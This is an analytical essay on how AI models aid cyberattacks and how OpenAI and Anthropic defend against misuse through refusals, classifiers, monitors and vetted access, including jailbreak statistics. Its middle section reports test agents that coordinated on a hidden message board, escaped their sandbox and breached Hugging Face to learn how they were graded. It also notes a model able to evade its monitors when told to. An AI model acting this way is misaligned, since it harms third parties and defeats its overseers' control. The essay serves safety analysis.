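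Hacking contests give mixed results on who benefits most from AI. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a three-day contest in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams that used AI did much better than those that did not, but less skilled teams did worse with it. The teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that used it may have differed in other ways.

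In *Skill or Shortcut?*, Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) examined six years of records from Carnegie Mellon University's online hacking competitions. By 2026, the median time to a first solution of a hard challenge was five minutes. They worry that students can now get the right answer without developing the skill. Lacking the skill is bad for a student's education, but it would not stop a criminal who only needs the answer.

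### The case for a small effect

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, make the most careful sceptical argument. They drew on more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels, and found a lot of interest in AI but little sign that it had reduced the skill needed for cybercrime. Unskilled criminals got little out of AI coding tools because they could already download ready-made scripts. Skilled ones mostly used AI for routine programming. AI made the most difference in schemes that criminals had already automated, such as social media bots and some romance scams.

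Novices already have a large supply of free hacking tools, so the common comparison between a novice with a model and a novice with nothing overstates what the model adds. A model adds most when nobody has yet written a script for the job, such as when a flaw has only just become public or a victim's systems are unusual.

However, Hughes and colleagues studied the ordinary criminal underground, not spies or organised crime groups, and people who find a profitable method may not post about it. Their paper came out in March 2026, before RAND's retest and the June case in which an amateur breached at least 14 companies.

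Attacks that use AI are also often clumsy. Google found that automated tools leave traces that are easy to notice, which gives an alert defender a chance to stop them. After the makers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most did not work. In May, Google announced that criminals had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, though their mistakes probably interfered with its use (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

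A high failure rate matters less when exploits take little effort to produce. If 300 exploits appeared and 95% were useless, attackers would still have 15 that worked, and they need only one. But somebody would probably have written a working exploit for the PHP flaws before long without AI, so AI may have saved attackers only a few days. That can still matter a lot to anyone who has not yet installed the fix.

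### What low-skilled attackers can now do

Anthropic disagrees with the sceptics and says that sophisticated attacks no longer require skilled attackers. But it hand-picked its cases, so they cannot show how often unskilled people succeed.

Talos, Cisco's security research team, studied chat logs that attackers had left behind and came to the more moderate conclusion that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what AI can do for them. One person who understood little about programming got a model to build a tool for flooding websites with traffic, and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions to use it with. But he had trouble getting the tool to work properly and had to keep arguing with the model for more help.

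Another operator knew a lot about bulk email but much less about programming. AI built and ran his mailing system, although his messages failed a standard authentication check throughout the recorded period. Many real attackers probably also have some of the skills they need but not others, so asking only whether AI helps "novices" or "experts" is misleading.

Guru and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.28) between an attacker's technical skill and the rest of their risk score. This need not contradict Talos's findings, because the score measures how worrying an attacker's use of AI is, while Talos looked at how well the results worked. An unskilled attacker can ask for something very dangerous and get a version that works poorly.

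The June 2026 attack by an amateur fits Anthropic's claim well, but one case cannot show how common such attacks are. RAND's retest found that publicly available models could by then carry out whole attacks on undefended systems from simple prompts, which suggests that the amateur's success was not just luck.

The underlying cause of these breaches is neglect, because attackers mostly get in through stolen passwords and unpatched machines, but that neglect is not new. A hospital with an outdated server was always vulnerable, though it was partly protected because few people had both the skill and the patience to attack it. Models make that combination less rare, and owners are slow to fix the underlying problems. jcmunera notes that in the data behind Verizon's study, it took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and badly set permissions.

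## What do developers' cyber safety claims rest on now?

OpenAI and Anthropic now argue that misuse of their strongest models will mostly fail, because the model will refuse, a monitor will catch the attacker, or the dangerous abilities will be open only to people the company has vetted. They no longer argue that these models are too weak to do serious damage. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it wrote that without safeguards the model's abilities "could be misused to cause serious damage", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. OpenAI conceded at least as much about Astra by rating it Critical.

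### What has to be true

An inability argument is about the model alone, while an argument from safeguards is also about customers, thieves and the company's own staff. For Astra, OpenAI says its safeguards must stop attackers from using the abilities that define the Critical level. The worst cases it considers are an exploit that can spread by itself through widely used software, an attack on critical infrastructure, and a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. For the argument to work, all of the following must hold:

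1. The model or a filter blocks seriously harmful requests, even if the attacker disguises them or splits them into innocent-looking pieces.
2. If something gets through, the company notices and acts before the attacker does severe harm.
3. The people who get fewer restrictions are who they say they are, and nobody else gets into their accounts.
4. Nobody steals the model itself, because a thief could run it without any of the company's safeguards.
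5. The model does not do the harm on its own initiative.

Refusals and filters together can stop more harmful requests than either can alone. If a model wrongly helps with 10% of harmful requests and a filter misses 10% of those, only 1% get past both. The 1% figure assumes that the two fail independently, but a cover story that gets past the model may well get past the filter too. In biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers to reduce this overlap. Neither layer helps if someone steals the model, so OpenAI also encrypts its stored copies of Astra and limits who can access them.

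### How the layers work

The model's own training is the first layer of safeguards. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse prohibited hacking tasks and can switch the model to a stricter setting for accounts it considers risky. In that setting, Astra also refuses most dual-use work, meaning work that both attackers and defenders do.

Classifiers are the next layer. At OpenAI, a fast classifier checks each conversation for messages about hacking or biology and passes them to a slower model, which decides whether to block the answer. For higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors activity inside the model writing the answer. If that activity suggests a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to let it continue.

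When Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 detect a request related to cybersecurity, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This is less annoying than a refusal for a user with an innocent question. But it still relies on a small claim of inability, that Opus 4.8 is much less dangerous than Fable 5. Attackers had already done a lot of damage with Opus models, though Opus 4.8 has its own cyber safeguards.

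A filter that judges one message at a time would probably have missed much of the 2025 espionage campaign, because each task looked harmless. So the companies also look for patterns across conversations. OpenAI gives its monitors more context for high-risk users. Anthropic requires most business customers to let it keep their conversations with Mythos-class models for 30 days, which some companies dislike for privacy reasons. In September, Anthropic introduced a system meant to let it look for misuse while protecting customers' data as well as if it kept none, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

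The companies can also act against suspicious accounts. OpenAI may review an account, monitor it more closely, restrict what it can do or ban it. This is slower than refusing a request, but it can stop an attacker who keeps rephrasing the same one.

### From about fifty organisations to the public

In April 2026 Anthropic's main safeguard for Mythos Preview was restricting access to a small number of organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic wanted them to find and fix flaws before attackers got a model this capable, which it expected to happen soon.

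Limited release is the easiest safeguard to defend, since people can't misuse a model they can't reach, but it weakens with each new user. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that Anthropic added 150 organisations to the program on 2 June, including power, water and healthcare companies.

A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier made broader access conditional on building good enough safeguards. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered to the Glasswing partners with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anyone who fully defeated Fable's cyber safeguards would therefore have Mythos's hacking ability, so Anthropic's safety claim now depended much more on the classifiers than on limits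 on who had access.

In August Anthropic took a middle course by letting business customers have Mythos 5 scan their code and list flaws with suggested fixes, but not letting them ask it for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from letting a user talk to the model directly. A list of flaws is still useful to an attacker, so this approach works only if the code customers scan is their own.

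In October Anthropic opened three tiers of access for security professionals, all including Mythos 5.1. Individual researchers can apply for the lowest tier under the *Cyber Verification Program*. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each organisation for the highest tier. In six months, Anthropic had gone from selecting about fifty organisations to taking applications from individuals.

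OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, which it split into two tiers in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Daybreak Blue is for ordinary defensive work such as finding vulnerabilities and analysing malware. Daybreak Red is for trusted partners who do riskier work such as penetration testing (UC Today, *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow*). When OpenAI released Astra in September, the public got the model with full safeguards, while a small group of testers got access to its advanced cyber abilities, with Daybreak Blue to follow.

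OpenAI measured how often the models completed tasks that defenders might legitimately need:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a system to test it) | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

The safeguards make a large difference, but so does access to the programme. An impostor with Daybreak Blue could get Astra to write most of these exploits. However, even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of advanced cyber work, much of which the programme is not meant to allow.

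### What the 91.5% refusal rate measures

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to give help it should refuse. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The margins of error are about three and five percentage points, so the difference isn't due to chance.

The gap is partly a result of how OpenAI built the test. It had AI attackers write prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, which puts Sol at a disadvantage. To check that Astra had not just learned to recognise particular attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker not used in training. Astra also did better than earlier models in a separate test where the attacker could adapt during a conversation. The improvement is probably real, but the gap might be smaller on attacks designed for Astra.

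Even a perfectly fair refusal rate would not equal the share of attacks that OpenAI prevents, because an attacker can try again. If each jailbreak independently had an 8.5% chance of working, an attacker with ten of them would have a 59% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915¹⁰). For Sol, the chance would be over 99%. Real attempts aren't independent, and repeated attempts may get the account banned, but a single success can be very useful if the same trick then works on other requests.

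The figure could also make the defences look weaker than they are, because OpenAI tested the model without its classifiers and other production safeguards. An attacker who got one harmful answer would also still have much more to do to break into a bank's systems.

OpenAI says it assesses risk at the level of whole operations, but the refusal rate counts individual requests. Attackers who split the work into tasks that each look legitimate might never be refused, and those who are refused might switch to another model or do the task by hand. Measuring how many attacks a safeguard prevents would require knowing what attackers did after a refusal.

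Tests of the whole system are more informative. OpenAI used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours on one part of its automated search for jailbreaks. The search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside companies looked for jailbreaks that worked broadly without making the model much worse at hacking, and found none. For Fable 5, Anthropic reported that outside hackers had found no universal jailbreak (one that removes the safeguards generally) in more than 1,000 hours. It also said the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief early test.

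OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and Anthropic says it is probably impossible to prevent them completely. Both companies aim to make jailbreaks take enough time and effort that they can catch people before much harm occurs. This is a sensible aim, but it makes their safety claims depend heavily on how quickly they notice jailbreaks.

### Harm without a malicious user

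OpenAI's safeguards for Astra also have to cover a second pathway, in which the model does harm that nobody asked for. Other OpenAI models had already done this in July.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was using ExploitGym to measure how well several models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. The AI agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but some that got stuck on their tasks began leaving messages for each other on an internal server. They also got onto the internet through previously unknown flaws. They then broke into Hugging Face using exposed credentials and more such flaws, ran code on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data.

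Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI got its own security alert on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack on Hugging Face with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible. They had worked out how to produce the right answers, but believed the grading system would also check how they had done it. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the grading worked, whereas OpenAI (2026) had said in July that they were after the test solutions.

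The agents attacked a company because they wrongly expected the grading to include a check that was not in OpenAI's version.

Some agents recognised that this was wrong and refused to take part. One recognised that the attack was unauthorised and paused, but carried on after another agent posted "GO" on the message board.

The incident is strong evidence of ability. The simulated networks in most earlier tests had no defenders, whereas these agents broke into a real company's live systems without its source code. The attack used unusual resources, including hundreds of agents working together and an internal model that OpenAI never planned to release. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, also took part.

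The incident shows a limit of vetted access, because checking who a user is doesn't help much when the model goes beyond what the user asked for. The user in this case was OpenAI itself. The incident is not evidence of misuse, since no person told the agents to attack Hugging Face. It also doesn't show that a criminal could have got the same result from the public version of Sol, because OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that apply to customers.

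OpenAI says its production safeguards would probably have prevented the incident, and that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Both claims are plausible, but it is easier to catch an attack after studying it. An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it. An OpenAI team noticed some message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not understand their significance. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

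OpenAI then built a test with the hardest ExploitGym tasks, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. OpenAI reported on 1 September that, without production safeguards, Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI later added a warning to Astra's system card that seeing no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable.

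A monitor also reads Astra's reasoning and actions, and can stop the model in most of OpenAI's products. The monitor runs alongside Astra instead of approving each step, so Astra could do something harmful before the monitor intervenes. Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI therefore regards alignment (training the model to behave as intended) as the main protection and monitoring as a second layer.

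### Stolen accounts

Vetting a customer does little to prevent misuse if a criminal then steals the customer's login. This objection is serious because attackers had already used stolen API keys and even a stolen copy of Claude Code.

The companies have responded with stricter account security. Individual members need OpenAI's Advanced Account Security setting to use Daybreak Blue. Anthropic is phasing out API keys in its lowest tier and will require phishing-resistant logins by 15 December. Until then, keys in that tier expire after seven days. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for weeks. Under this rule, they would have had to steal its replacements to keep their access.

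These measures don't stop a dishonest employee or someone who controls an approved user's computer. Monitoring still applies to both, but their requests may look much like the approved user's normal work. The safest arrangement is probably to give customers a patch without access to the model, though this is also the least useful to an expert.

### Comparable models elsewhere

OpenAI expects that many models from other developers, including open-source ones, will soon be about as capable as those in the Hugging Face incident. An attacker who can download such a model doesn't have to get past Astra's refusals or apply for Daybreak.

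This objection doesn't refute the claim that Astra itself is safe enough to release, and may slightly support it, because Astra adds less to attackers' abilities if they already have something similar. But it means good safeguards at two companies could leave the world about as dangerous as before.

Anthropic replies that the delay itself is valuable because Glasswing gives defenders time to fix flaws before similar models spread. How much the delay helps depends on how many people install the updates, so it works for a browser maker that can send a fix to everyone, but much less well for a hospital with a neglected server.

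### Friction for defenders

The same safeguards also hinder defenders. Axios reported in August that many of them faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI said before releasing Astra that its safeguards would initially cause more friction than it wanted, and the 2.4% completion rate for exploits under standard access supports this. Anthropic also tuned Fable 5's classifiers cautiously, although it said early data showed that more than 95% of sessions never switched to the older model.

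Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, thought the Hugging Face incident was the strongest evidence yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Hugging Face had used open-source models to reconstruct the attack, while the attacking agents ran on some of OpenAI's best models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme.

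The general reply is that ordinary users can still do much of the defensive work, such as reviewing their own code and fixing known flaws, while professionals can apply for more access. Anthropic has also set up a $35 million fund of credits for securing open-source software, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers defenders $1 billion in credits. Approved security companies can put OpenAI's cyber models into their own products and services, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. These products and services are probably the best hope for the hospital, which is unlikely to have a security team with time to apply.

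But the developers now help decide which defenders get the best tools, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out. Anthropic may turn down organisations whose identity it cannot verify, and it is more cautious about those that mainly serve armies, spy agencies or the police. These criteria are reasonable for preventing misuse, but they will exclude some honest defenders.

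### Who can check the evidence

Researchers with access to a model can check a claim of inability by giving the model a hard task. A claim about safeguards is harder to check because the most important evidence is in the developer's logs. OpenAI used an internal report to decide that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, but the public system card contains only a summary of that report.

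OpenAI has a good reason not to publish a full account of its defences, since that would help people get around them. It can still share the details privately with outsiders. The four companies that looked for jailbreaks in Astra had more information about its safeguards than ordinary users have. METR received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts from the Hugging Face incident.

METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, however, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. METR says nothing OpenAI removed was important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The investigation did not cover the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems or OpenAI's plans for preventing another incident. So METR's findings are good independent evidence of what the agents did, but they don't confirm that the new safeguards work.

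A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticised OpenAI's terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access and independence the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR itself has since called for deeper investigations of such incidents, to examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, which is a long time for a company that wants to release its next model.

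## Is cyber the first domain where the inability claim failed in real use?

Cyber is probably the first such domain, but only in a limited sense. In May 2025 Anthropic concluded that its models lacked cyber capabilities that posed a catastrophic risk, and within months spies were using Claude to break into companies and government agencies. The spies did real harm but didn't cause a catastrophe, so nobody has shown that the conclusion was wrong. Developers had already begun to give up the equivalent claim about biology, without waiting for an attack. Fraudsters have also misused the models on a large scale, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a policy that depended on their models being bad at fraud.

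### Three ways a claim of inability can fail

An inability claim can be false from the start because the model already had the ability and the tests missed it. Proving this requires showing that the same model could have caused the harm in question, perhaps with a better agent framework than the testers used.

A claim of inability can also become outdated when a newer model has the ability. The original testers were right about the model they tested, but anyone still relying on their claim is mistaken.

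Finally, a claim can be true but too narrow. A company may be right that its model can't help anyone shut down a power grid, but the model might still help someone steal from a dental practice. People may do a lot of damage with the model in ways the claim doesn't cover.

The remedy depends on which of these happened. A developer whose claim was false needs better tests, one whose claim became outdated needs to test more often, and one whose claim was too narrow needs to consider smaller harms.

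### Was Anthropic's conclusion false when made?

As far as outsiders can tell, the espionage campaign did nowhere near catastrophic damage. If "a handful" of intrusions means five, and each cost the victim $100 million, which is more than Anthropic estimated for an average attack on a large company, the total would be $500 million. That is 0.5% of Anthropic's lowest estimate of the annual cost of cyberattacks. Reaching $200 billion, roughly the least that OpenAI's "hundreds of billions" could mean, would take 400 such campaigns.

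Clean-up costs are a poor measure of espionage, since a stolen government secret may do harm that can't be measured in money. The low total also doesn't prove that Anthropic was right. Spies usually want to read files without being noticed, so this group had little reason to attempt the kind of economic damage that Anthropic feared. A criminal group with the same framework might have done more of it.

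The campaign did resemble, on a small scale, Anthropic's own scenario of elite attackers using an expert-built framework to run many operations in parallel. But the company's claim had a weakness: it set no figure for what would count as catastrophe, so hardly anything short of an actual catastrophe could have shown the conclusion to be false.

Anthropic's scenario already included an expert-built framework, so Anthropic should have allowed for the frameworks that attackers might soon build when it drew its conclusion. Even if the attackers' framework was new, that doesn't quite show that the conclusion was true in May and merely out of date by September.

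### What Anthropic wrote about Claude Sonnet 4.5

A statement Anthropic made in late September 2025 is harder to defend. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reported feedback from expert testers that the model was "unable to conduct mostly-autonomous or advanced cyber operations". Anthropic had detected the espionage campaign about two weeks before releasing the model, and six weeks after the release it announced that Claude had done 80–90% of the campaign's tactical work. The spies were probably using an older model, but Sonnet 4.5 matched or beat Opus 4.1 on almost every cyber test, so it should have been able to do the same work.

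The two statements are compatible only if "mostly-autonomous" is read strictly. Anthropic had tested Sonnet 4.5 on nine simulated networks, and on five of them neither it nor any earlier Claude model obtained a critical asset. Anthropic saw this as a "critical gap" in the model's ability to run an attack from start to finish with little help. But the spies helped Claude by giving it a purpose-built framework and having people approve the important steps.

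Anthropic had also stopped using its Incalmo attack toolkit in these tests, because the models had improved enough to try the networks with an ordinary command line. That is a sensible way to test what a model can do by itself, but a worse way to test what a well-equipped attacker can do with it, and attackers were showing the value of such a toolkit at about the same time. Anthropic warned in the card that better frameworks, more attempts and looser limits on the model's output might already unlock a good deal of untested ability.

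Anthropic also wrote in the card that a model might help an advanced attacker, such as a state, by doing only a smaller part of an attack. A model that can't run most of an operation alone could therefore still be very useful to a spy agency.

So either the statement about autonomy was false in the ordinary sense of the words, or Anthropic exaggerated Claude's independence in November. Both are probably partly true. But the company's main conclusion in September was again about catastrophe, and the campaign does not refute it. Anthropic may also have had little time to consider the campaign, since its ten-day investigation would have ended only days before the release. The card's conclusions about cyber risk cite test results and testers' impressions, but not the campaign.

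### Overtaken, or too narrow?

Newer models, such as Mythos Preview, did exceed the limits claimed in 2025. But the campaign is not an example of this, because the spies were probably using models covered by Anthropic's May conclusion or its August update for Opus 4.1.

The claim is best described as true but too narrow. Anthropic had ruled out catastrophe, but its models were then used for espionage and extortion. On this view, the espionage campaign may not have been the first failure. Anthropic says it identified the earlier extortion case in June 2025, one month after releasing Opus 4, so the criminal could have been using either that model or an older one.

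The data theft does not refute the inability claim itself, which was about catastrophe. But developers use claims of inability to justify doing without stronger safeguards, and some of the harm from that decision fell on the people whose data was stolen. It is not known whether stronger cyber safeguards would have stopped the spies sooner.

### Biology: giving up the claim without an attack

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that "our models' own limitations" had so far given it confidence that its models were safe to release, in both biology and cyber. By the end of that summer, this argument no longer held for biology.

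Anthropic was the first to give up the inability claim for biological weapons, in the same document in which it cleared Opus 4 on cyber. In its trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group used basic internet resources, while other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The control group scored 25% on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 would add significant risk.

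Opus 4 was therefore within the acceptable limit, but Anthropic judged the result too close to the limit to rule out the danger. This was reasonable with such small groups. The margin of error on each score was 13 points, and if the control group's true average had been 20%, the ratio would have been above 3. Every participant's plan still contained critical failures. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards anyway, and said it had not established that the model needed them.

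Anthropic had to be able to rule out the danger in biology, but for cyber it only had to believe that the danger was absent. It had set no numerical threshold for cyber, reported no comparable trial with people, and treated a general improvement on its most realistic tests as compatible with safety. The difference between the two standards is understandable, because the worst case in biology is a pandemic. But if Anthropic had applied its biology standard to cyber, it might well have stopped relying on the inability claim in May 2025.

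OpenAI followed on 17 July, when it released ChatGPT agent and treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution. It had warned in June that its coming models might pose a high biological risk, according to Axios. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI used almost the same words about cyber when it released GPT-5.3-Codex nearly seven months later.

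### What misuse in biology has looked like

No known biological attack prompted these decisions. The nearest thing to evidence from real use is in Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, which describes five cases of researchers using Claude for work that could serve either medicine or weapons, including research on dangerous viruses and the redesign of toxins. Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm, and it says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat. It is more worried that researchers linked to states of concern routinely evade its access controls.

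One case provides a rare check on a claim of inability in biology. In May 2025, Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4, unlike Opus 4, did not need the stronger biological safeguards. A researcher later spent weeks using Sonnet 4, and then the small model Haiku 4.5, to plan experiments on bird flu in mammals. Anthropic's classifiers block such work on its stronger models. The company estimates that Claude mainly helped with clerical work, such as data analysis and study design.

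If that estimate is right, the weaker models were about as limited as Anthropic had thought. But this is not a very direct test, because the 2025 threshold was about helping people with basic technical training, and this user was a working scientist. Anthropic was also judging the usefulness of its own product and did not publish the conversations.

Anthropic no longer offers the same reassurance about its strongest models. It says that tests clearly showed its 2025 models were well below the point where they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that the evidence about current models is uncertain. The developers withdrew the claim about biology because they could not rule out such help, and there is no public record of biological misuse comparable to the cyber break-ins.

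### Fraud, influence operations and persuasion

The report also describes a company in China that used Claude to run more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people. The apps had told these people they were meeting humans, and users paid to keep the conversations going. The company also hired real people for video calls to make the apps seem genuine.

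This fraud reached far more people than the espionage campaign reached organisations, but it was a failure of a safeguard, not of an inability claim. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, even in a few where its own reasoning had identified the harm. Anthropic's scaling policy covered weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and autonomous capabilities, and OpenAI's framework tracked biology and chemistry, cyber and AI self-improvement. Neither had a threshold for fraud, so neither company needed to argue that its models fell below one.

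Persuasion is a less clear case. OpenAI tracked it as a dangerous ability until April 2025, so its general statement that its models were too limited to cause severe harm arguably applied to persuasion until then. The company then dropped the category because it tracks only risks that meet five conditions: the harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with older tools, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit these conditions and that many of its problems needed society-wide solutions, but it did not say that its models were unpersuasive. It kept its ban on using its products for political manipulation.

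Anthropic tested whether Opus 4 refused to help with influence operations, and a refusal is not evidence of inability. One prompt asked for social media posts aimed at military families with false claims about a candidate. Anthropic did claim inability in 2026, when it wrote that a version of Claude Opus 5 without refusals was still "well below" what an autonomous influence operation would require, based on a test in which the model had to run a campaign by itself. This claim is as narrow as the cyber claims of 2025. A propagandist who used Opus 5 to write posts would not refute it, because people would still be running the operation.

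Cyber is therefore the "first" failure partly because developers chose to make claims about it. They predicted that their models could not cause severe harm through hacking, which could be compared with events, but they made no such prediction about fraud.

### Did tests or attackers give the first warning?

OpenAI first treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cyber almost five months after Anthropic detected the espionage campaign. The company said it did so because the model had passed all three of OpenAI's test thresholds, not because of the campaign. OpenAI had released two models as below High in the five weeks after Anthropic announced the campaign, so the news evidently did not change its ratings by itself.

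This is partly defensible, since the spies had used a competitor's product. But Anthropic wrote in November that the case probably reflected how frontier models behaved in general. If so, it was evidence of what a skilled group could do with OpenAI's models, regardless of how those models scored on puzzles.

Anthropic saw warning signs in tests and in real misuse at about the same time. Shortly before it announced the campaign, the company argued that models had become useful for both attack and defence. Anthropic says it based this on tests showing that cyber capabilities had doubled in six months, and that it had also been tracking real attacks. It had expected these capabilities to keep growing, but was surprised by how quickly attackers used them at scale.

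The first hint came even earlier, in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in tests on two of three simulated networks with the help of Anthropic's attack toolkit. The spies later did something similar on real networks, which was the first proof that the ability was already useful to attackers.

With the strongest models, Mythos Preview and Astra, the companies acted on test results before anyone had reported criminal misuse. The attack on Hugging Face is a partial exception. It came a few weeks before the Astra decision, but it happened during one of OpenAI's own tests and involved no outside attacker.

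### Small failures that developers could correct

On a fairly optimistic reading, this is how a safety claim ought to fail, because the first known failures were small compared with a catastrophe and the developer noticed them in time to respond. The critic of OpenAI's rewritten framework had expected small-scale misuse to come first.

Anthropic's account of its response supports this reading. After the campaign, Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers and began building systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It also argued that the abilities the spies had exploited were essential for defence, and its investigators used Claude to analyse the evidence. Within five months, OpenAI was applying High safeguards to a model without proof that the model needed them.

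The word "correct" is the weak point in this reading. Anthropic shut down the spies' accounts, but other attackers went on to use the same method. Investigators learned of the amateur who breached 14 companies only because the owner of a hacked server copied his files. Nobody can count the cases that everyone missed, so misuse will always look easier to detect than it is.

### Why the lesson may not carry over

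A more pessimistic reading is that this mistake is unusually easy to recover from in cyber. Attackers typically make many attempts and leave records on the victim's machines, and owners can often repair the flaw afterwards. Fouad Matin of OpenAI made a similar point about defended networks to Axios in December 2025. Cyber harm also varies widely in scale, so many small thefts can occur before anyone attacks a power grid. There may be no such warnings before someone uses a biological weapon.

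OpenAI wrote in a footnote to its April 2025 framework that experience with released models is an important source of information about existing risks, but that for new kinds of severe harm a company may need strong safeguards against things that have never happened. The footnote predates the September intrusions, but it is a good reason not to wait for a biological equivalent before putting such safeguards in place.

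Misuse in biology is also harder to recognise. Anthropic points out that the same experiment can lead to a vaccine or a weapon, and that a capable user can hide its purpose. Even the user may not know the purpose. The Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. In one of Anthropic's five cases, a platform serving virologists regained access to Claude within days of being banned, and its developer arranged for more permissive models to handle requests that Claude would refuse.

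The contrast can be overstated. Someone with a dangerous biological plan still needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill, so a model's mistake in biology may take months to lead to a weapon, while a working exploit can do damage within minutes. Some cyber harm is also impossible to repair, since nobody can take back 300,000 stolen identity records. OpenAI tracks cyber risk because it thinks the worst attacks would be immediate or impossible to undo.

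Still, the pessimists have the better argument about other domains. In the campaign, a handful of break-ins revealed the problem before anything much worse happened, but there is no guarantee of that elsewhere. For example, OpenAI still relied on a claim of inability for AI self-improvement, the ability of models to speed up AI research, in February 2026, when it said that GPT-5.3-Codex did not reach High. If such a claim failed, it would probably fail first inside the company's own research programme, where there would be no hacked customers to report it.
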